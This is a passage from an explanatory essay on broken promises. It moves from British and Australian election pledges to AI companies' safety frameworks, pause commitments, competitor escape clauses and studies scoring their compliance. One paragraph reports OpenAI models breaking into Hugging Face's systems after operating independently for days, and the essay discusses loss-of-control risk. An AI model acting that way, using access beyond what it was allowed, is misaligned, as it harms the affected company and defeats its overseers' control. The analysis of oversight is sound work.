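Their other reason was that the party hadn't won. Vince Cable, the minister responsible for the increase, argued that the coalition agreement now bound the party, rather than its manifesto. This is a good defence of dropping the plan to abolish fees, which needed a majority the Liberal Democrats didn't have, but a poor one of breaking the signed pledge, because any MP can vote against a bill, and 21 of Cable's colleagues did. People also can't get out of one promise by later making an incompatible promise to somebody else. In any case, the coalition agreement allowed Liberal Democrat MPs to abstain on fees, which would still have broken the pledge, but less seriously than voting for the increase.

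The policy had some merit. Graduates repaid nothing until they earned a reasonable salary, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research group, calculated that the lowest-earning 30% or so would pay less than under the old system. An MP could honestly have believed that the increase was better for students than the cuts to universities that might have replaced it. But MPs who signed the pledge had committed to vote against an increase, whatever they thought of its merits.

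At the next election, in 2015, the party's share of the vote fell from 23% to 8%, and it kept only 8 of its 57 seats. Its poll ratings had already fallen steeply by the autumn of 2010, before MPs voted on fees, as left-leaning supporters reacted to the coalition itself. Junior coalition partners also tend to lose votes whatever they do. So although people often blame tuition fees for the defeat, it's impossible to tell from the result how many votes the party lost by breaking its pledge. In 2012 Clegg apologised for making the pledge, but not for raising fees. He said the party shouldn't have promised something it wasn't absolutely sure it could deliver.

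### Labour's promise on tax

Labour won a very large majority in 2024, so it had no coalition partner to blame for any broken pledge. It had promised not to increase taxes on working people, and therefore not to raise National Insurance, VAT or income tax rates. The broader promise is probably too vague to count as a pledge under Thomson and colleagues' definition, because nobody had settled who "working people" were. The promise on the three taxes was to leave things as they were, and parties nearly always keep promises of that kind.

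The argument about the wording began with the government's first Budget, in October 2024, which raised the National Insurance that employers pay. Ministers said the promise covered only employees' contributions. Paul Johnson, then director of the IFS, pointed out that the manifesto didn't say so and called the increase a straightforward breach.

A year later the government seemed ready to break the promise openly. On 4 November 2025, three weeks before the Budget, Rachel Reeves declined to repeat it in a speech in Downing Street. She later told the BBC that keeping to the manifesto would require deep cuts in investment. Lucy Powell, Labour's new deputy leader, said publicly that the party should keep to the manifesto it was elected on. The Resolution Foundation had suggested adding 2p to income tax and taking 2p off employees' National Insurance. This would have raised about £6 billion, mainly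 from pensioners, landlords and the self-employed, and most employees' bills would hardly have changed. It would have broken the promise as written but largely served its purpose of protecting working people.

In mid-November Reeves dropped the idea of raising the main rates and settled for the longer freeze on thresholds. Her Budget also raised most tax rates on dividends, savings and rent by two percentage points. Labour could say that its promise on rates covered only earnings from work, but the manifesto sentence doesn't include that limit either.

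Reeves again gave explanation (b), citing a more pessimistic productivity forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and a less stable world economy. The OBR later disclosed that higher wages and prices had more than made up for the revenue lost to the productivity downgrade, and that it had told her before her speech that she was on course to meet her main budget rule narrowly. Part of the shortage came from the government's own decisions, including its retreat from planned cuts to disability benefits. Dropping a benefit cut breaks no promise, but a government that has chosen to spend the money has a weaker excuse for needing more.

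The general problem was also foreseeable. During the 2024 campaign, the IFS accused both main parties of a "conspiracy of silence" about the tax rises or spending cuts that would follow the election. The exact productivity forecast was new, but a shortage of money was the most likely reason for a tax promise to become uncomfortable, so this was also mainly (a). Even so, the promise on rates has outlasted the leaders who made it, and Andy Burnham's government has kept it too.

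Neither the Liberal Democrats nor Labour relied much on (c), the claim that others were not keeping comparable commitments. An election pledge is usually unilateral, so a rival's broken promises have little bearing on it.

### A pledge owed to a party

Some politicians make a separate promise to their own party. All of the Australian Labor Party's federal MPs and senators meet as a caucus and undertake to vote as it decides. The caucus can release them by allowing a free vote. Unlike an electorate, it meets regularly, so members can ask it for a release and get an answer.

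Fatima Payman became a Labor senator for Western Australia in 2022. In June 2024, during the war in Gaza, she voted for a Greens motion calling on the Senate to recognise a Palestinian state, after Labor failed to amend it to say that recognition should come as part of a peace process. When she said she would do the same again, the party suspended her from the caucus indefinitely. She left Labor in July and kept her seat as an independent.

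Payman could point to reason (b), since the war began more than a year after her election and she regarded it as a matter of conscience. But a rule that members vote with the majority matters only when a member disagrees, and the party needs it most when the disagreement is serious. She must have known that such a vote might come, even if she couldn't have known the subject. On this view her case was (a), though an unusually sympathetic one, because she broke the pledge out of moral conviction rather than for advantage. Breaking it ended her career in the governing party.

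Her better argument is a version of (c). Labor's national platform already supported recognising Palestine, so she could say that the caucus was failing to follow the policy the party's members had agreed. That would free her if she had promised to follow the caucus only as long as it followed the platform. But under the rule, the caucus decides when and how to carry out the platform, and colleagues who had set aside their own objections to other policies had kept their side of the agreement.

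Leaving the Labor Party ended Senator Fatima Payman's duty to follow its caucus in future votes, but didn't settle whether she should have kept her seat. Fewer than 2,000 people had given her their first preference by name, while hundreds of thousands had voted for the Labor list on which she was third. Some of those voters may have expected her to vote with Labor. Others may have expected her to support the party's platform on Palestine, and she could reasonably claim to have served them better than the caucus did. Australia recognised a Palestinian state in September 2025, which suggests that her view was not far from Labor's, but doesn't show that she was free to act on it before the party did.

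### Whether a harmful pledge still binds

Edmund Burke, a politician and writer, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. On this view, an office-holder who comes to believe that keeping a pledge would do harm should break it. His duty is to the whole public, including children and people who voted for someone else, and a promise to some people can't entitle him to harm others. Labour won its majority in 2024 with about a third of the vote, so most voters never accepted its offer on tax.

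The opposing view is that a politician who makes pledges has already used his judgement in deciding what to promise. Voters chose him partly because of what he said, and they can't take back their votes when he changes his mind. He is also a poor judge of whether breaking the pledge is better for the public, because it may be much better for him.

In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (Liberman, 2019), Alida Liberman treats campaign pledges as promises that candidates offer and voters accept by electing them. She distinguishes a politician who gives in to temptation from one who has come to believe, with good reason, that a different policy is much better. The second politician has not been weak-willed, and whether she should break her promise depends on whether the other policy actually is better. This seems right when keeping the pledge would cause serious harm, but the threshold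 for breaking it needs to be high, for the reasons Ross gave.

Liberman suggests that voters can release a politician from a pledge by recalling her or by not re-electing her. Few countries allow recalls, and by the next election the government has usually already kept or broken the pledge. Defeat also removes the politician's power to keep the pledge, which isn't what voters want if they still like her and would only have her drop one policy.

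A government that wants to break a pledge can ask voters first, though. In 1922 the Conservative leader Andrew Bonar Law promised not to make any fundamental change to Britain's trade policy in that parliament. His successor, Stanley Baldwin, decided a year later that only tariffs could reduce unemployment. He considered himself bound by the promise and called an election to get out of it. The Conservatives lost their majority, and within weeks Britain had its first Labour government. Baldwin's example shows how a politician can take both a promise and his new judgement seriously, and why few have copied him. A referendum on the one question would be less risky for the government, though hardly practical for every pledge.

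### When it was wrong to promise

If release is so difficult, politicians need to be more careful about what they promise. Liberman sets four conditions for a permissible promise. Its content must be morally acceptable, it must not deceive, the promisor must be firmly committed to it, and she must be realistic about her abilities. A pledge to do something seriously harmful to the public fails the first condition, but most disputed pledges raise harder questions about the other three.

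Liberman is mainly concerned with politicians who aren't sure they will keep a promise. The doubt may be external. A farmer who knows the government might seize his land for a road can still promise it to his daughter, provided she knows this too. Or the doubt may be internal. If the farmer thinks his friends' mockery may lead him to give the land to his son instead, he shouldn't promise it to his daughter. Either he isn't fully committed, or he is committed to something he doesn't believe he will do. Liberman thinks many campaign promises are like this, because politicians know they will face pressure from donors, lobbyists and the next election.

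The main doubt about the Liberal Democrats' manifesto promise to abolish tuition fees was whether they would have the power to keep it. They were unlikely to govern alone, and informed voters knew it. But each MP could keep the signed pledge, because it depended only on his or her own vote. The senior figures who already expected to give way on fees should not have let colleagues sign it, let alone signed it themselves. Clegg's apology for promising something he wasn't sure he could deliver fits the manifesto better than the pledge, which he could have kept by voting against the increase in fees.

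Labour also had the power to keep its tax promise, but keeping it might require spending cuts that the party would find intolerable. If its leaders privately expected to prefer a tax rise to those cuts, Liberman's argument implies that they shouldn't have made the promise. If they believed that economic growth would let them avoid both, they may have failed her test of realism instead.

The pledge data allow a rough check on whether parties' promises are realistic. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that people shouldn't promise against the evidence, but that the evidence often supports believing they will succeed where others have failed. A British party that expects to govern alone can point to a record of 86%. A small party that hasn't governed recently and can enter office only as a junior partner has much less reason for confidence. Yet Thomson and colleagues found that parties don't fully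 adjust their promises to the obstacles they can expect. If they did, those in coalitions would promise less and fulfil as large a share as anyone else. Thomson and colleagues don't think promising less would necessarily be good for democracy, because ambitious pledges unite a party's factions and give voters a real choice.

Hedging has drawbacks too. A candidate could promise only to *try*, but if the outcome is up to her, this makes her choice look like something she might be unable to do, and voters can't easily tell whether she tried. She could instead make the pledge conditional, such as promising not to raise income tax unless the official forecast worsens by a stated amount. Liberman objects that nobody can list every condition in advance, and that once a condition fails the politician owes voters nothing, not even an apology. This objection is weaker for tax, where most of the danger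 comes from a few published figures. With such a condition, voters in 2024 would have known what they were being promised, although a rival with a simpler promise might have won more of their votes.

Politicians who doubt their own resolve can also set themselves a penalty for giving in. Carmen Trutanich, running for city attorney of Los Angeles in 2008, promised not to seek higher office during his term, and said he would buy a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar if he did. He ran for district attorney in 2012, lost badly and never bought the advertisement. Liberman suggests he should have paid the newspaper in advance and told it to print the advertisement if he ran.

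## What AI developers' safety frameworks promise and how far companies comply

AI developers make pledges to the public in documents called safety frameworks, which state which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models reaches them. Each company writes its own framework, can publish a new version whenever it likes, and mostly decides for itself whether it has complied, whereas a political party that breaks a pledge eventually has to face the voters again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage the risks from such capabilities are still voluntary.

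### The if-then form and where it came from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, described the usual form of these pledges in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it, until they are. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

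Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain the same form in the language of risk management. One indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and another how well the safeguards work. In an invented example, a company sets its threshold at breaking into four of ten well-protected test systems, and requires filters that stop 99% of misuse attempts. A model that breaks into two systems can go on sale without the filters. A model that breaks into five needs them, and if they stop only 95% of attempts, the company has to wait.

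People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on a promise like this, because it requires little of a company until a model reaches the threshold. But by then the company has its most capable and probably most valuable product ready to sell, so time inconsistency is an obvious risk.

The idea was about a year older than Karnofsky's essay. In September 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Each developer would state which capabilities it could handle with its existing protections, and when it would pause until those protections improved.

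METR foresaw that a less careful developer might overtake one that stopped, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue if it was convinced that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that continuing was no longer safe. Most companies would find that embarrassing to tell a government, and the embarrassment works a bit like the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, which discourages a country from using its escape clause in an ordinary year.

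At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

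The Seoul text is stricter than METR's proposal in that it makes no exception for what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so a company that wants to build a riskier model can raise its threshold instead of breaking its promise. Neither government gained any power to stop this.

### Four frameworks compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the safety frameworks in force in June 2026. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of outside experts reviewed the frameworks for it. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, Meta owns Facebook, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

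| | What the company promises | Who judges compliance | What permits a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | Safeguards at two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", and a pause in development at "Critical" | A staff advisory group, which the leadership can override | A rival's release of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| **Google DeepMind** (April 2026) | To test models against "Critical Capability Levels" and respond when they reach one | Unclear; no audit, and no identified body that can halt a release independently of executives | Reviewers consider the earlier pause commitment void |
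| **Meta** (April 2026) | To assess and reduce cyber, chemical, biological and loss-of-control risks | The company; the board has no specified power over releases | A weakened pause commitment and a narrow definition of the risks covered |
| **xAI** (August 2025) | To restrict help with weapons and limit the risk of losing control of its models | No defined decision-maker or oversight body | Nothing connects a breached threshold to a decision about release |

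None of the four companies makes its promise to anyone in particular. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission of benefiting "all of humanity", but humanity as a whole has no way to release the company from a promise. In practice, each company releases itself by publishing a new version. Owens thinks a promise gives someone else the right to decide, and on that view a promise that its maker can rewrite at will is hardly a promise at all. On Scanlon's view, the company might still owe something to people it deliberately assured, such as staff who took a job because of the framework or officials who held off regulating.

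Meta and xAI have less need for an escape clause. Meta only considers an outcome if it is plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable in its effects. A slow harm that could be repaired later falls outside the framework, however large it is. xAI's thresholds for a catastrophe include numbers of deaths and amounts of economic damage, but the reviewers found no procedure that would make the company act on them and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

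OpenAI's text is firmer, and outsiders have accused the company of breaking it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI released it without the safeguards against model misbehavior that the framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't demonstrated such autonomy.

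OpenAI may have read its own text correctly, but it interpreted an ambiguous promise when the stricter reading would have been against its interests, as Rachel Reeves did with Labour's promise on tax rates. It also had to judge whether the model met the standard for autonomy, and long-range autonomy is one of the capabilities that the framework leaves for further research. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after reportedly operating independently for days. As Fortune pointed out, that would seem to meet the standard.

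In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. This adds scrutiny, but both bodies belong to the organisation that made the promises.

The framework does seem to have some influence on OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI judged that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Smaller training runs continued, so this was less than a pause in development, but it was the first time the company had paused any part of its work over safety.

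### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already cause. The clause applies if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

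1. OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

"Severe harm" here means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reasonably interpreted the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure, though OpenAI insisted that it would make any changes cautiously.

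The clause makes part of the framework a conditional commitment, so OpenAI wouldn't be defecting if it used the clause as written. Hobbes would have approved of OpenAI dealing with reason (c), that others are not keeping comparable commitments, before the problem arose. OpenAI must also announce the change, which prevents quiet evasion.

But OpenAI's clause is far easier to invoke than METR's. A company using METR's clause has to admit that what it's doing is no longer safe and blame the race, while one using OpenAI's has to announce only that overall risk has hardly changed. Outsiders can't easily check that claim because the company holds the relevant data, and the company has a reason to want it to be true.

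It isn't clear whether the clause will last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework and didn't mention rivals' safeguards. It was still applying the "Critical" threshold on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that it gave another model the same rating on 5 November. No rewritten text seems to have appeared by mid-November, so the April 2025 clause is probably still in force. OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded that OpenAI expanded it in August with an article on the Hugging Face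 incident.

Google DeepMind similarly wrote, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the problem applied to all the developers, because "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

### How marginal-risk clauses can lower every standard

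The figures in this example are invented. Three companies, A, B and C, each sell a powerful model. A's and B's models have good safeguards, and each has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. C's model has weak safeguards and a 40 in 10,000 chance. The total chance of a catastrophe that year is about 60 in 10,000.

A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's. They interpret "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk" as allowing any change that raises the current total by no more than 10%, as long as they remain safer than C. A goes first and saves money by letting its own risk rise from 10 to 16, which raises the total from 60 to 66. B can now add 6.6, which is 10% of the new total, and they continue taking turns.

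| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| **After one change each** | 16 | 16.6 | 40 | 72.6 |
| **After two changes each** | 23.3 | 24.6 | 40 | 87.8 |
| **After three changes each** | 32 | 34.2 | 40 | 106.3 |

After a fourth change, A and B are both just under 40, and the total is close to 120, twice what it was. Neither company raised the total by more than 10% at a time, and each could truthfully say it was safer than C throughout.

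The requirement to stay safer than the rival keeps safety from falling below C's level. But C's own clause might include only the 10% test, with no requirement to be safer than anyone. When the total is 120, C can add 12 and move from 40 to 52. A and B then have room to become less safe too, and the process has no natural end.

The problem is that each company measures its change against a total that includes the others' earlier changes. If the companies instead measured against the original 60 and counted all changes since then, A's first step would use up the whole allowance and the total would stop at 66. A company could also promise an absolute limit on its own model's risk, whatever its rivals do, which is roughly what the Seoul commitments describe.

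But there is a real argument for marginal-risk clauses, which the illustration obscures by adding the three risks together. Suppose criminals want to use a model to attack power stations. If everyone A turns away can get the same help from C, A's safeguards prevent nothing, and A loses customers. Marta is in much the same position when the newcomer is about to empty the well to fill his swimming pool.

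The argument is much weaker if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model. C's carelessness doesn't make an accident at A less likely or harmful, so those risks add up. A reasonable clause would therefore exclude loss of control and cover misuse, where A can show that its safeguards no longer make a difference. OpenAI's clause, however, covers every category in which the framework sets capability levels, including AI self-improvement, where much of the danger comes from the developer's own systems.

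Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. Their warning is about what the wording allows. To show that standards have weakened in this way, we would need evidence that one company lowered its safeguards because another had done so first.

### Scoring the commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect "model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Fifteen companies signed that year and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such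 as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

Unlike the fulfilment rates for election pledges, these percentages depend on what companies chose to publish. Thomson and colleagues could check laws and budgets to see whether a government had cut a tax, but Wang and colleagues had only the companies' disclosures, so a zero means they found no evidence that a company had kept its commitment. A company may protect its weights very well and sensibly keep quiet about how, since a detailed description might help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments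 was a promise to publish anything. Some of the signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, all scored at least 60%, and companies that signed earlier tended to do better. This may be the selection problem that von Stein identified with the IMF. OpenAI, for example, may have been testing its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders could see whether they had changed anything.

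Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere got the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

The low score of 34% is measured against an ideal framework that SaferAI proposed, which includes practices that nuclear engineers took decades to develop. It may be fairer to compare companies with what AI companies have already shown to be possible. A company that adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal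 audit, although appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

The wording of the frameworks matters at least as much as the scores for judging compliance. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that promised to consider a pause has kept its promise even if its executives discussed one briefly and decided against it. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders have little to judge their decisions against.

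Some companies weakened their commitments or made them less specific in later versions without clearly explaining why. A revision may be a good response to new evidence, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell this from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. Companies that want people to believe they are responding to facts nobody foresaw, which is reason (b), could publish such a list with little effort.

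### The review that found companies retreating

The public radio story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, July 2026) covered the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, a third-party review that accused companies of "moving the goalposts". The seven graders included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who has studied the political costs of backing down from threats.

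The assessment covered nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Reviewers graded each company in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged the grades. No company scored higher than C+ overall. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which hadn't published frameworks, got F.

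The index also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One reviewer thought Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by dropping its pledge. The effect on other companies is hard to establish, especially as OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months earlier.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models for others to adapt and scrutinise. These are good reasons for caution about the grades, which depend on the judgement of a few people. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare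 the old and new versions of a framework.

The index doesn't confirm the SaferAI study fully independently, either. The institute's own panel did the grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The two groups' agreement that thresholds are vague and oversight is weak therefore rests partly on shared evidence and indicators.

Weakening a pledge is also different from breaking one. A company that rewrites its framework years before any model reaches the threshold has changed its mind in public and given people time to react, whereas one that does so the week a model is about to cross it has avoided the promise just when it was supposed to matter. The grades don't distinguish between these cases, and a list of when companies changed their frameworks and tested their models would be better evidence of good faith.

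### What happens inside the companies

Outsiders can't tell from a company's safety framework whether the company follows it. A company could ignore an excellent framework, or be very careful despite publishing a vague one. Readers can't see whether executives overrode their safety advisers, or whether staff under pressure to release a model ran its tests in a way that kept it below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful and couldn't verify individual companies' claims.

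Even a few direct questions can produce useful information. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its external testing related to its internal use of models, and it said outside testers had finished only after a period of "broad internal use". That period may be the riskiest if the danger is that a model might act against its developer's wishes, but checking only whether external testing took place before public release would not have revealed it.

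Companies have begun to give some outsiders internal access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results.

This could be a big improvement on reading documents, but outside evaluators have described difficulties that access alone doesn't remove. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model would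 behave in other settings.

Checking a company's conduct is in some ways easier than predicting a model's behaviour, because companies keep minutes of meetings and employees remember what their managers asked them to do. An assessor with access to the minutes and the employees could look for cases where a safeguard threatened to delay a profitable release, and find out what the company did.

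## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and eleven others later adopted similar ones. The policy's best-known feature was a commitment to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026 without ever having had to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, defended the change at length and critics answered him publicly, so both sides' reasons are unusually easy to examine.

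### How the wording changed

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each listing the safeguards Anthropic needed before it could train or release models with certain dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy's central promise. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay new releases.

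The policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy's example of a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent. If AI could help stop that actor, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions.

Version 2, in October 2024, had a much broader escape clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework six months later. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's clause, which was in a footnote, made all the company's commitments conditional in principle. Still, the condition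 was specific to a rival's conduct, and Anthropic's summary of the new version repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers working for a powerful state and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports on this work, but it does not promise to wait until it can make such an argument.

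As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards. It didn't lower any already in place. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic said it removed the commitment because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", but looked likely enough to prepare for. It revised the policy four more times by July, and the same sentence remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version. Anthropic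 therefore gave up the commitment because of a situation it expected but that had not yet occurred.

Later revisions both strengthened and weakened Anthropic's commitments. Version 3.4 gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to demand an external review of the company's risk reports. But Anthropic now promises the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it promised them to all staff with regular clearance in version 3.0.

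### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic makes a promise that depends on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
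| **All its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| **A rival has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. The first promise also runs out, because a pause uses up the lead that triggered it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A lead of that size would allow a short pause at most.

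Both promises to delay also apply only when Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence, so it may continue whenever it is unsure about its rivals. Karnofsky defends this on the grounds that a company rarely knows what safeguards its rivals have or how capable their unreleased models are. If Anthropic had promised to pause unless it could prove that its rivals were careless, he argues, it might have to pause at great cost when nobody thought it useful. He sees the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, with small advantages and small drawbacks.

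In version 3.4, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This is better than saying nothing about those cases, but Anthropic could keep the promise by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He says they had three aims: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A company could serve all three aims without ever pausing unilaterally. He doesn't think unilateral commitments to pause were ever a good idea, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made one.

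He first objects that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies. They would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money, while Anthropic would look deluded. He also thinks a pause would weaken Anthropic's case for regulation, because the leader of a race is in a better position to propose a draw than someone who has dropped out.

His second objection is that companies may have no strong evidence either way about whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. A developer that stops as soon as it can't prove its model safe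 will therefore stop long before it can persuade anyone else to. METR's escape clause was based on the assumption that the danger would be obvious enough by then for a public warning to work.

The third objection is that severe penalties distort risk assessment. Staff generally understood that the next levels would require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years. He therefore felt enormous pressure to find that the models were still below the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Similarly, Marta and her neighbours would be reluctant to measure the well if whoever first found it below a certain mark had to go without water for a month.

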